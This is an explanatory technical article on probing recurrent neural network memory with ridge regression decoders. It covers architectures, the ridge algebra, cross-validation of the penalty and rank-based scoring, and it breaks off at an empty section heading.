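# Testing what recurrent networks store in memory with ridge regression probes

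## Recurrent memory and what a linear probe asks of it

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves as short-term memory. Some designs add an external memory, such as a bank of slots or a matrix that the network rewrites as it reads. Training adjusts the network to produce the right answers without specifying what these memories should hold, so a person cannot tell what the numbers represent by looking at them. Ridge regression probing is one way to find out. A researcher records the memory while a trained network reads many sequences, then fits a linear regression that predicts some piece of content from the recordings, using a penalty (the "ridge") to keep the regression's weights small. The researcher then checks whether the regression predicts that content on new sequences.

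In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested recurrent networks on generated short stories about an evening in a coffee shop. In one story, Alice sits down with Bob, the words "poet_performs chris" appear, and after eight more words the network receives the query "qpoet". The right answer, "chris", is no longer in the input, so the network needs memory to do better than chance. The researchers also ruled out the obvious shortcuts. Every word was a random vector of 50 numbers, so nothing about "chris" marked it as a poet's name, and in the hardest version they drew new vectors for the names in each story. The plot branched at random, so the poet's position in the story varied. Because the query comes last, the network has to remember every name it might need.

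### Where a network can keep a name

The general form of the recurrent update is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that input, and $f$ is the same function, with the same trained weights, at every step. If the network has no external memory, everything it retains of the earlier words has to pass through $h_{t-1}$. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, works differently: it keeps a pair of vectors for every past word, so its store grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe the recurrent alternative as compression. A state of fixed size makes each step cheap, but the model can only be as good as what the state has kept.

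The plain recurrent network, in the form Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, computes $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$. The tanh function keeps each number in the vector between −1 and 1. Every step recomputes the whole vector, so a trace of "chris" remains after the next eight words only if the recurrent weights $U$ carry it through each update.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and makes it easier for a recurrent network to retain information. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) gives its core as two equations, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t z_t$ and $h_t = o_t \psi(c_t)$. Here $c_t$ is a second vector called the cell state, $z_t$ is the new content, $\psi$ is a squashing function, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. A cell keeps its number almost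 unchanged while its forget gate $f_t$ stays near 1 and its input gate $i_t$ stays near 0. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state appears in $h_t$. When $o_t$ is 0, the cell state can hold the poet's name while $h_t$ contains no trace of it, so a probe's result can depend on which of the two vectors a researcher records.

Both of these designs keep everything in vectors. The Neural Turing Machine of Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, adds a slot buffer: a matrix $M_t$ whose rows are memory slots. A controller network, which may itself be an LSTM, reads the buffer as a weighted sum of slots, $r_t = \sum_i w_t(i) M_t(i)$, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It writes in two stages, first erasing and then adding:

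$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t] + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

The erase vector $e_t$ specifies what to erase, and the add vector $a_t$ contains the new content. The controller can set its weights by comparing a search vector with the contents of the slots, or by shifting from the slot it used last. These operations are differentiable, so the network can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. Such a network could store "chris" in one slot, leave that slot unchanged for the rest of the story, and read it when "qpoet" arrives. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) continues work on this design.

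Fast weights are another way to get more room. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, gave a recurrent network an extra weight matrix that changes while it reads:

$$A(t) = \lambda A(t-1) + \eta\, h(t) h(t)^T$$

At each step, the network multiplies the old matrix by a decay factor $\lambda$ and adds the outer product of the hidden state with itself, scaled by $\eta$. Multiplying this matrix by the current hidden state gives a sum of past hidden states, with more weight on those that are recent or similar to the current one. The matrix's capacity grows with $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of hidden units, while the hidden state's grows only with $H$. Ba and colleagues showed the benefit on a task much like the poet question, in which the network reads pairs of letters and digits, then one of the letters, and must give the digit paired with it.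 With 20 recurrent units, the LSTM got 60.81% of the answers wrong and the fast-weights network 1.81%. With 100 units neither made any errors, so a large enough hidden state can also do this task.

Many current recurrent models use a close relative of fast weights, a matrix memory that stores pairs of vectors. One vector of the pair, the key $k_t$, works as a label, and the other, the value $v_t$, is the content. In its simplest form the memory is

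$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the query vector the network uses to look something up. Writing out the product shows how the lookup works: $S_t q = \sum_i v_i (k_i^T q)$. Suppose all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the query equals the key stored with "chris". Then every term but one vanishes and the value for "chris" comes out exactly. Where keys overlap, bits of other values come out with it. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular keys, so in a long text some overlap is unavoidable.

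The mLSTM, the matrix version of the LSTM in Pöppel and colleagues, puts gates on this update, so that old pairs can fade and new ones can go in more or less strongly. DeltaNet deals with the overlap more directly. Its update, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, made fast enough to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, is

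$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t (S_{t-1} k_t - v_t) k_t^T$$

The term $S_{t-1} k_t$ is the memory's current output for this key. The update moves that output towards the new value, and $\beta_t$ sets how far. When $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) extends this rule.

Mamba belongs to the state-space family, whose update $h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$ is linear in the state, with output $y_t = C_t^T h_t$. Gu and Dao's new idea was to compute the update's parameters from the current input. The most important parameter is the step size $\Delta_t$. A large $\Delta_t$ nearly clears the state and writes the current word into it, while a small one leaves the state mostly unchanged. To keep the poet in memory, a Mamba layer needs a large enough $\Delta_t$ at "chris" and small ones afterwards.

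### The probe and why it is linear

A probe, also called a decoder, is a small model that a researcher fits after the network is trained, to predict some chosen content, called the target, from the memory state. The memory state is the recorded contents of the hidden state or external memory at one step. The network stays frozen while the researcher fits the probe. For the poet question, the memory state might be the slot buffer when "qpoet" arrives, laid out as one long vector $m$, and the target would be the 50 numbers that stand for the poet's name. A linear probe predicts the target as $\hat{y} = W m + b$. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because a probe has adjustable parameters of its own but does not change the network it measures.

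The probe is linear because a more powerful one, though it would presumably find more, might compute the answer itself. If the memory state were just a transcript of the story, a large neural network used as a probe could learn to search the transcript for the poet. Its success would show that the task is learnable, which was already known, but not that the network under study had picked out the poet. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) explain that they use a linear model because the probe should read information out, not perform complex computations of its own.

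The form in which a network stores content also matters. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the picture helps a person who needs to run. Similarly, a network's later layers can only use content in a form they can process, and they usually begin by taking weighted sums. Linear decodability is therefore a sign that the rest of the network can use the content, but only a rough one, because a researcher fits the probe's weights to find the content and nothing guarantees that the network has learned similar weights. Linear probes also have the advantage that fitting them is a convex problem with no false optima, so a low score does not mean that the fitting procedure failed.

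### Four different claims

Discussions of probing tend to slide between several statements about the network. For the poet question they are:

1. The memory state carries information about who the poet was.
2. A linear probe can predict the poet's name from the memory state, better than some stated baseline, in stories that played no part in fitting it.
3. The network uses this information, so that changing it would change the answer.
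4. The network gets from story to answer by a particular mechanism, for instance by writing the poet's name into a reserved slot and reading that slot when the query comes.

A good probe score on held-out stories is evidence that the information can be decoded linearly, and therefore that it is present. A poor score does not show that the information is absent. Suppose two units are each +1 or −1 equally often, independently of each other, and the probe has to predict whether they agree. The two units together determine the answer, but neither alone carries any information about it, and the best linear prediction from the pair is a constant, so a linear probe would score at chance.

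Whether a system uses the information that can be decoded from it is a further question, which neuroscientists have debated for longer than machine learning researchers have. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" and will pick up any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. They cite a brain-imaging study in which a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5/MT+. Since V5/MT+ is the region known to specialise in motion, accuracy alone would have pointed to the wrong region.

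In recent work on matrix memories, whether a ridge probe could decode the stored content has not always matched whether the network used it. In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), setting one block's memory matrix to zero before the query cut accuracy to 3.4% or less in each of three training runs, so the network depended on that matrix. Yet ridge probes on the raw matrix failed to recover the stored values to the standard the researchers had set. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which mLSTM models had failed to learn a recall task but ridge regression could still decode part of the content from their memory.

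Even proof that a network uses the information in its memory would not show how it uses it. One network might reserve a slot for poets, while another might store "chris" next to a tag meaning "poet" and search for the tag later. Both would have the name in memory, and erasing it would ruin the answer in either case. Telling the two apart requires a more specific prediction about what is stored, where, and when.

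### Where the method came from

The probing procedure comes from brain imaging. In *Beyond mind-reading*, Norman, Polyn and colleagues (2006) reviewed methods for working out what a person was looking at or thinking about from the pattern of activity across many small volumes of a brain scan. They describe four steps: choose which measurements to include, sort them into labelled patterns, train a classifier on some of the patterns, and test it on the rest. These steps apply almost unchanged to a network's memory states, saved after each word. Chen and colleagues credit the brain-imaging work as the inspiration for the ridge regression analysis in their study of the coffee-shop stories, and Kenneth Norman is an author of both papers. The 2006 review also included the caveat about use, noting that finding information about something in a brain region is "no guarantee" that the region has a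 causal role in behaviour.

Alain and Bengio applied the idea to deep networks for image recognition, fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer they inspected. Hupkes and colleagues applied it to recurrent networks, under the name "diagnostic classifiers", to learn how a network computes its answers. They trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, to work out bracketed sums one symbol at a time, and considered two strategies it might be following. A recursive strategy solves each bracket separately and combines the results later, while a cumulative one keeps a running total. Partway through 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), just after the 3, the recursive strategy gives −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative strategy gives 6. The researchers fitted linear probes to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden state. On expressions with nine numbers,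 the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at 0.95 and with the recursive values at 0.52.

Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy. Their comparison is a good one because it tests two definite hypotheses against each other instead of asking whether a single score is high. But a probe can't support their general rule that high probe accuracy indicates that the network computes the information in question. High accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded, and a running total could be easy to decode from a network that got its answer some other way. Their results also fit the cumulative strategy imperfectly. The probes for it did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and the decoded totals changed smoothly where the strategy would produce jumps.

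In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of this kind of probing to 2016–2019. They warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

The method is still used on current architectures, now more often alongside an experiment on the network itself. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (October 2026) fitted linear probes to the flattened recurrent states of two Mamba-2 language models with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. The models had to find one person's entry in a long list, and the probes had to predict that person's profession, from 20 options, using states recorded after the models had read the entry. Adding a word that flagged the right entry made the profession decodable in earlier layers, and more strongly.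 To test directly whether the models used the stored information, the researchers turned to a version of the task with phone numbers. They copied the gate values for about ten tokens from a run with the flag into a run without it, and accuracy rose to nearly the level of the flagged run.

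## Recording memory states and fitting the ridge decoder

The ridge decoder takes only a few lines of code. Most decisions that affect its score come earlier, when a researcher chooses what to record and which sequences to keep for testing. The coffee-shop study by Chen and colleagues is a convenient example because its networks are small and its procedure is simple.

### From a trained network to a table of numbers

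The researcher freezes the trained network, turns off anything random, and runs the network on a new set of sequences. Chen and colleagues built 100 stories with identical frame text and different names. The tenth word therefore plays the same role in every story, so the recordings made after it are comparable. But the probe then covers only one version of the plot.

After every word, the researchers saved the hidden state, which had 50 numbers in all four networks. They also saved the 50 by 50 matrix of the network with fast weights and the buffer of their reduced Neural Turing Machine, which had 128 slots of 20 numbers each. They flattened each matrix into a row of 2,500 or 2,560 numbers. The order of the entries doesn't matter as long as it is the same in every recording. Flattening ties each of the probe's weights to one fixed place in the memory, and some researchers instead multiply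 the matrix by a key and decode the result.

The time step to record depends on what the probe is meant to test. A recording made just after "poet_performs chris" tests whether the name was stored in memory, while one made at "qpoet" tests whether it is still there.

The recordings from one step form a table $X$, with one row per story and one column per feature (a single number in the memory state). A second table, $Y$, has the targets in the same order. Here, each target is the 50 numbers that stand for the right name. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate decoder for each role in the story and each memory component. A decoder for the flattened fast weights has 2,500 × 50 = 125,000 weights, and Chen and colleagues had 80 stories to fit it on.

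### Splitting by story

They kept the other 20 stories for testing. Dividing the data by story is straightforward with one recording per story, but harder when a researcher pools recordings from many steps. The memory after one word usually resembles the memory after the next, and both recordings have the same target because the poet is the same throughout the story. If the researcher assigns recordings to the two sets at random, almost every test recording will have a near copy in the training set, labeled with the right answer. The probe can then score well just by matching stories, even if nothing in the memory marks anyone as the poet. Assigning whole stories to one set or the other prevents this. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* also scores its mLSTM probes on sequences not used in the fit.

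Brain recordings pose the same problem. In *Voluntary control of semantic neural representations by imagery with conflicting visual stimulation*, Fukuma, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2021) used ridge regression to predict the meaning of film scenes, represented as vectors of 1,000 numbers, from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Their 3,600 scenes were one second apart, in clips with a median length of 16 seconds, so most scenes had close neighbours. To avoid overestimating accuracy, they kept all scenes from the same film in the same group. They grouped the recordings by day where they could for a decoder that had to work on a later day. The right split depends on the kind of new case the probe must handle.

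After splitting the data, the researcher centres each feature and target by subtracting its mean over the training stories, then adds the target means back to the predictions. This has the same effect as giving the regression an unpenalised intercept. Many researchers also standardise the features by dividing each one by its standard deviation. The researcher uses the training stories' means and standard deviations to transform the test stories, as in the study by Fukuma and colleagues.

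Computing these figures from only the training stories, rather than all 100, has no drawback and avoids a possible bias in the estimated error. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich, 2019) shows that rescaling features before the split can cause this bias even when the rescaling ignores the targets, as it does here. The bias can go in either direction, and its size depends on the details of the problem.

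### Solving for the weights

Ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error, summed over all training stories and all 50 target numbers. The second is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. (Because each recording is a row here, $W$ is the transpose of the matrix in $\hat{y} = Wm + b$.) At the minimum the derivative is zero:

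$$-2X^T(Y - XW) + 2\lambda W = 0$$

Collecting the terms in $W$ gives $(X^TX + \lambda I)W = X^TY$, and therefore

$$W = (X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}X^TY$$

With 80 stories and 2,500 features, $X^TX$ has no inverse because most of its eigenvalues are zero. Adding $\lambda I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$, so the inverse exists for any positive $\lambda$. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, credits this remedy to Hoerl and Kennard, who proposed it in 1970. The "ridge" is the row of $\lambda$s added along the diagonal. The solution is the same as fitting a separate regression for each of the 50 target numbers, but all 50 use the same inverse. As *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (2026) points out, most of the computation therefore depends on the number of features and not on the number of outputs.

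That cost is still considerable for a 2,500 by 2,500 matrix, and there is a way round it. Multiplying out shows that

$$(X^TX + \lambda I)X^T = X^T(XX^T + \lambda I)$$

since both sides equal $X^TXX^T + \lambda X^T$. Moving the two brackets to opposite sides as inverses gives an equivalent solution:

$$W = X^T(XX^T + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

The matrix to invert is now 80 by 80, with one row and column per story. The arithmetic needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so this inverse takes about 30,000 times less arithmetic than the original. For the 50-unit hidden state, the original formula takes less arithmetic because it inverts a 50 by 50 matrix.

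The 80 by 80 version also shows how the decoder makes predictions. Each entry of $XX^T$ is the dot product of two stories' recordings, which measures how similar they are. The prediction for a new recording is a weighted sum of the training answers, with weights that depend on these similarities. Near copies of test stories in the training set are so harmful because they get a large weight and have the right answer. Using a weighted sum also limits what the decoder can predict. Eighty random names are enough to span a space of 50 dimensions, so a mixture of them can point at a name that never occurred in the training stories. If the training stories had used only six names for the poet, every prediction would be a mixture of those six, and the decoder could not properly represent a seventh.

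### What the penalty does

The singular value decomposition shows how $\lambda$ changes the fit. It writes the centred table as $X = USV^T$. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the memory, meaning a pattern of features that vary together from story to story, and the singular value $s_j$ measures how much the stories differ along that direction. Substituting this into the ridge solution gives the fitted values

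$$\hat{Y} = \sum_j u_j \, \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda} \, u_j^T Y$$

where $u_j$, the matching column of $U$, gives each story's position along the direction. Without a penalty, the fraction would be 1 for every direction. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with $s = 10$ keeps 99% of its contribution, one with $s = 1$ keeps 50%, and one with $s = 0.1$ keeps 1%. Ridge regression thus relies on the directions in which the memory varies most, and can miss content that sits in the others.

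This shrinkage is useful because it makes the estimated weights less sensitive to noise. If the targets contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then by Hastie's formulas the estimated weight along a direction has variance $\sigma^2/s^2$ without a penalty and $\sigma^2 s^2/(s^2+\lambda)^2$ with one. For $s = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the variance falls from $100\sigma^2$ to about $0.01\sigma^2$. The penalty also introduces bias, because it removes 99% of any true weight along that direction.

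Adding up the fractions gives the effective degrees of freedom,

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda}$$

which is roughly the number of directions the fit really uses. The three directions in the example count as 1.5.

The same $\lambda$ can be a mild penalty for one memory and a severe one for another. Dividing every feature by 10 divides every singular value by 10, so the fraction becomes $s^2/(s^2 + 100\lambda)$, as if the penalty were 100 times stronger. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.0$ for every network and memory component. With 80 stories, a direction along which the recordings have a standard deviation of 1 has $s^2 = 80$ and keeps 99%. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps 44%, and one with 0.01 keeps less than 1%. If the numbers in a memory buffer vary a tenth as much as those in the hidden state, the buffer might score lower only because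 of the penalty.

Standardising the features only partly evens out the effect of the penalty on the hidden state and the fast weights. The squared singular values of a standardised table add up to the number of stories times the number of features. For the hidden state the sum is 4,000, spread over at most 50 directions, or 80 on average. For the fast weights it is 200,000 over at most 79 directions, or about 2,500 on average. A penalty of 1 is weak in both cases, but relative to the data it is about 30 times weaker for the fast weights. Standardising also magnifies features that hardly vary, such as the contents of a slot that the network rarely writes to. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each component, or setting it so that the effective degrees of freedom match, is fairer.

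How much the shrinkage matters depends on how predictions are scored. Chen and colleagues compared each prediction with the candidate words by cosine similarity, which depends on the predicted vector's direction but not its length. If the penalty shrank every direction in the memory by the same factor, the predicted vector would get shorter but the ranking would stay the same, so only unequal shrinkage can change the ranking. Because cosine similarity ignores length, even an enormous penalty need not ruin the ranking. As $\lambda$ grows, $W$ approaches $X^TY/\lambda$, and the prediction becomes proportional to $\sum_i y_i (x_i^T x)$, where each training answer $y_i$ is weighted by the similarity between its recording $x_i$ and the new recording $x$. A matrix memory looks up values in the same way, with keys in place of the recordings and values in place of the answers.

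Strictly, this holds only if the mean target is zero or the researcher leaves it out of the prediction. The penalty does not shrink the mean, so when the rest of the prediction gets very short, the mean determines the ranking. For 80 random word vectors of length 1, the mean is only about 0.11 long, so it has little effect on the ranking until the shrinkage is heavy.

When there are more features than training stories, a good fit on the training stories is not evidence that the features encode the target. A linear fit to a table of 80 rows and 2,500 columns can usually reproduce any 80 answers exactly, even randomly shuffled ones. Ridge regression leaves a fraction $\lambda/(s^2+\lambda)$ of the target unexplained along each singular direction, where $s$ is the singular value. With $\lambda = 1$ and $s^2$ around 2,500, that fraction is 0.04%, whatever the target is.

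### Choosing lambda

Chen and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1.0 in advance, so the test stories could not influence it. But 1.0 is an arbitrary choice, and a poor value can make the decoder miss content that it would recover with a better one. The usual alternative is cross-validation. The researcher divides the training stories into, say, four groups, fits the decoder to three of them with each value of $\lambda$ on a grid, and scores it on the fourth. The researcher repeats this until each group has been held out once, then chooses the value with the best average score.

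Ridge regression has a shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every story is a group of its own. The researcher fits the decoder once, to all the training stories. If $e_i$ is its error on story $i$, then the error of a decoder fitted without that story would be exactly

$$\frac{e_i}{1 - R_{ii}}, \qquad R = X(X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}X^T$$

$R_{ii}$ measures how strongly a story's own answer affects its prediction. Stories with a large $R_{ii}$ have more influence on the choice of $\lambda$, and *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) studies how much one observation can change that choice. If there are more features than stories, the numerator and denominator of the fraction both approach zero as $\lambda$ does. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) avoids this problem by rewriting the formula in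 terms of $XX^T$.

The shortcut has two drawbacks for memory probes. It leaves out one row at a time, so when a story has several recordings, near copies of the left-out row stay in the fit. It also measures squared error, and the $\lambda$ that minimises it may not be the one that ranks candidates best.

The test stories must not influence the choice of $\lambda$, whichever method is used. Nested cross-validation ensures this by choosing $\lambda$ in an inner loop that uses only the training data. Fukuma and colleagues divided their scenes into ten groups and used each group once as the test set. For each test set, they ran a second cross-validation on the other nine groups over 17 values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^8$, took the value that gave the highest correlations, and refitted the decoder to all nine groups. They then predicted the scenes in the tenth. The chosen $\lambda$ can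 differ between test groups, which is fine because the final score is for the whole procedure.

Choosing $\lambda$ on the test set inflates the score, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Suppose the memory contains nothing about the poet, and the researcher measures the share of candidates ranked below the right name, averaged over 20 test stories. The score expected by chance is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.065. The best of five independent attempts would average about 0.575. Scores for neighbouring values of $\lambda$ are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, though some remains.

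This happens in published work. In *Spin-Network Quantum Reservoir Computing with Distributed Inputs*, Askari, Kora and Simon (2025) simulated a four-qubit memory and fitted a ridge readout to recover the product of two earlier inputs. They chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best memory performance on the test data and write that this ensures robust generalisation. It does not, because test data used to choose $\lambda$ can no longer be used to measure how well the readout performs on new data. Since the readout has only four qubits to read from, this choice probably inflated test performance only slightly.

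*Constant-Memory Recall* also chose $\lambda$ on its evaluation set, so it calls its probe results descriptive. The bias matters less for its main finding, which was negative. Choosing $\lambda$ this way can inflate a probe's score, but it can't explain why the probes that read from the matrix reached an average cosine similarity of at most 0.167.

### Other decoders a researcher could fit

Ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with $\lambda = 0$, can do badly even when there are more stories than features. Hastie simulated 100 data points with 54 features, close to the 80 stories and 50 hidden units of the coffee-shop study. The least-squares weights were erratic, and a suitable penalty brought them much closer to the true ones. When features outnumber stories, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest norm,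 which ridge regression also approaches as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

In another of Hastie's simulations, again with 100 data points, the test error without a penalty rose to a sharp peak at an intermediate model size, about 100 parameters, then fell as the model grew larger, a pattern known as double descent. The error of a well-tuned ridge fit stayed fairly flat. So without a penalty, a probe on a 50-unit hidden state with about 50 training stories could do much worse than a probe on a 2,500-number matrix, for reasons unrelated to what either memory stores.

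Logistic regression suits targets that are classes, such as one of 20 professions. It gives probabilities only for classes in the training data, whereas a ridge decoder that predicts a word vector can identify a name that was not in the training data. With more features than stories, some set of weights will usually separate the classes perfectly, so logistic regression needs a penalty to stop the weights from growing without limit. Logistic regression also has no closed-form solution, so the exact leave-one-out shortcut is not available.

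A nonlinear probe can be a small neural network or a slightly modified ridge regression. The 80 by 80 solution uses the recordings only through their dot products, so replacing each dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, gives a nonlinear decoder with the same algebra. For instance, squaring the dot products lets the decoder use products of pairs of features. It can then tell whether two units agree, a task on which a linear probe scores at chance. However, because the decoder is more powerful, a high score is weaker evidence about the network.

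### The best penalty in theory

An echo state network is a recurrent network whose random weights stay fixed. Researchers train only a linear readout from its hidden state, often by ridge regression, as with a probe. In *A Random Matrix Perspective of Echo State Networks*, Moahker, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) worked out how well such a readout predicts new sequences. They used random matrix theory, which gives precise results for very large tables of random numbers. Their results apply in the limit where the number of units and the number of training sequences $N$ grow together. Each input is a sequence of $T$ numbers, and the target is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

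For a linear network, they found that reading from the hidden state amounts to ridge regression on the inputs themselves, except that older inputs count exponentially less. This makes the readout better than ridge regression on the raw inputs when there are few training sequences and the target depends on recent inputs, and worse when there is plenty of data or the target depends on much older inputs. It also removes the double-descent peak, because only a few directions in the hidden state vary enough to matter.

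They also give a formula for the best penalty when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable: $\lambda^* = (T/N)\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, which is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. As printed, the formula is upside down. With no noise at all it would require an infinite penalty, which would shrink every prediction to zero just when the data are perfect. Their own error formula gives the opposite ratio. For a network that does not discount older inputs, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

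$$\frac{\kappa^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + c\,\sigma^2}{(1+\kappa)^2 - c}, \qquad c = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \lambda = \kappa\left(1 - \frac{c}{1+\kappa}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is a rescaled version of the penalty. Minimising this gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{T}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

With $T = N$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 4$, the corrected penalty is 0.25 and gives an error of 1.56, while the printed formula gives a penalty of 4 and an error of 2.86. Moahker and colleagues report that the lowest error in a simulation fell close to their predicted value. The two formulas agree when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, so a simulation at that ratio could not show which is correct. The group's follow-up is *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, by Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) (the two papers spell the first author's name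 differently). It extends the theory to any frozen representation, including the middle layers of a trained network, and repeats the inverted formula.

An earlier result supports the correction. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, found that with noise of variance 1 the best penalty is $\gamma/\alpha^2$, where $\gamma$ is the number of features per training example and $\alpha^2$ is the expected squared length of the true weights, so the best penalty is weaker when the signal is stronger. This holds even for correlated features, but it assumes that every feature has a small, independent, random effect on the target. Moakher and colleagues note that without such an assumption, there is generally no simple formula for correlated inputs.

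These three papers define $\lambda$ relative to the average error per training example. If the error is summed instead, as in the coffee-shop decoders, the equivalent penalty is $N$ times larger. It equals $T\sigma^2/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the noise variance divided by the average squared weight, and does not depend on the number of training sequences. Hastie derives the same ratio differently, by treating the true weights as random draws from a normal distribution.

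For a memory probe, the noise is the part of the target that a linear readout of the memory state cannot predict. Content that has partly faded therefore tends to need a stronger penalty than content the network has just written, and one fixed $\lambda$ is unlikely to be best for both. The formulas can't give the right value in advance because they require the signal strength, which the probe is meant to measure. In practice, researchers have to choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation over a wide grid, separately for each memory component and time step.

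## Scoring the decoder by the rank of the correct answer

The decoder's prediction for a held-out story never exactly equals the vector for "chris", so the researcher needs a way to judge whether it is close enough. One way is to compare it with a list of possible answers, the candidate set, and count how many of them are closer. Chen and colleagues did this with the words in their stories, in four steps:

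1. Compute the cosine similarity between the prediction $\hat{y}$ and each candidate $c$, which is $\hat{y} \cdot c \,/\, (\lVert\hat{y}\rVert \lVert c\rVert)$.
2. Sort the $N$ candidates from most to least similar.
3. Find the rank $r$ of the correct answer, which is 1 if it comes first and $N$ if it comes last.
4. Convert the rank to a score, and average the scores over the held-out stories.

### Two formulas for the score

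Chen and colleagues scored the decoder with $1 - r/N$ and gave the maximum score as 1 and the chance level as 0.5. If ranks start at 1, both figures are slightly too high. With 80 candidates, about the size of the vocabulary in their behavioural tests, the best possible score is 79/80, or 0.9875. A random rank averages $(N+1)/2 = 40.5$, so the chance level is about 0.494.

A cleaner version is

$$1 - \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

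which is the share of wrong candidates that the correct answer beats. It runs from 0 to 1, and a random ranking averages exactly 0.5. As *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) notes, $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is the probability that a wrong candidate picked at random outranks the correct one.

This version also equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. As a similarity threshold is lowered, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong ones. With a single right answer, the curve stays at 0 until $r-1$ wrong answers have passed the threshold, then jumps to 1, so the area under it is $1 - (r-1)/(N-1)$.

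The first formula gives $(N-1)/N$ times the second. The difference hardly matters with 80 candidates, but with six, the first formula has a maximum of 0.83 and a chance level of 0.42. The scores calculated below use the second formula.

The scoring also needs a rule for ties. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, examined published code for matching and completing databases of facts and found several incompatible rules. Some programs put the correct answer first among candidates with equal similarity (the optimistic rule), and others put it last. If a memory buffer never changes, the decoder predicts a vector of zeros and every candidate gets a similarity of 0. The optimistic rule then gives a perfect score to a memory that contains nothing. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend averaging the best and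 worst possible ranks, which gives a score of 0.5 here.

### Rank accuracy in brain decoding

Researchers who decode brain scans call the second formula rank accuracy. In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) scanned 16 people while they read 180 words, each shown with a sentence, a picture or a cloud of related words. They fitted ridge regressions to predict each word's vector of 300 numbers from 5,000 small volumes of the scan, leaving out ten words at a time. They then ranked all 180 words by similarity to each predicted vector. The average rank accuracy was 0.74, which puts the correct word at about 48th of 180.

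The ranking gives partial credit for predictions close to the right meaning, which Pereira and colleagues wanted. They also applied decoders trained on single words to scans of people reading sentences, where many of the candidates were about the same topic. Rank accuracy was 0.76 among 384 sentences in one experiment and 0.79 among 243 in another. Random word vectors, like those in the coffee-shop study, don't encode similarity of meaning, so if "chris" comes fifth, the four names above it are not similar to "chris" in any useful sense.

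### What an average can hide

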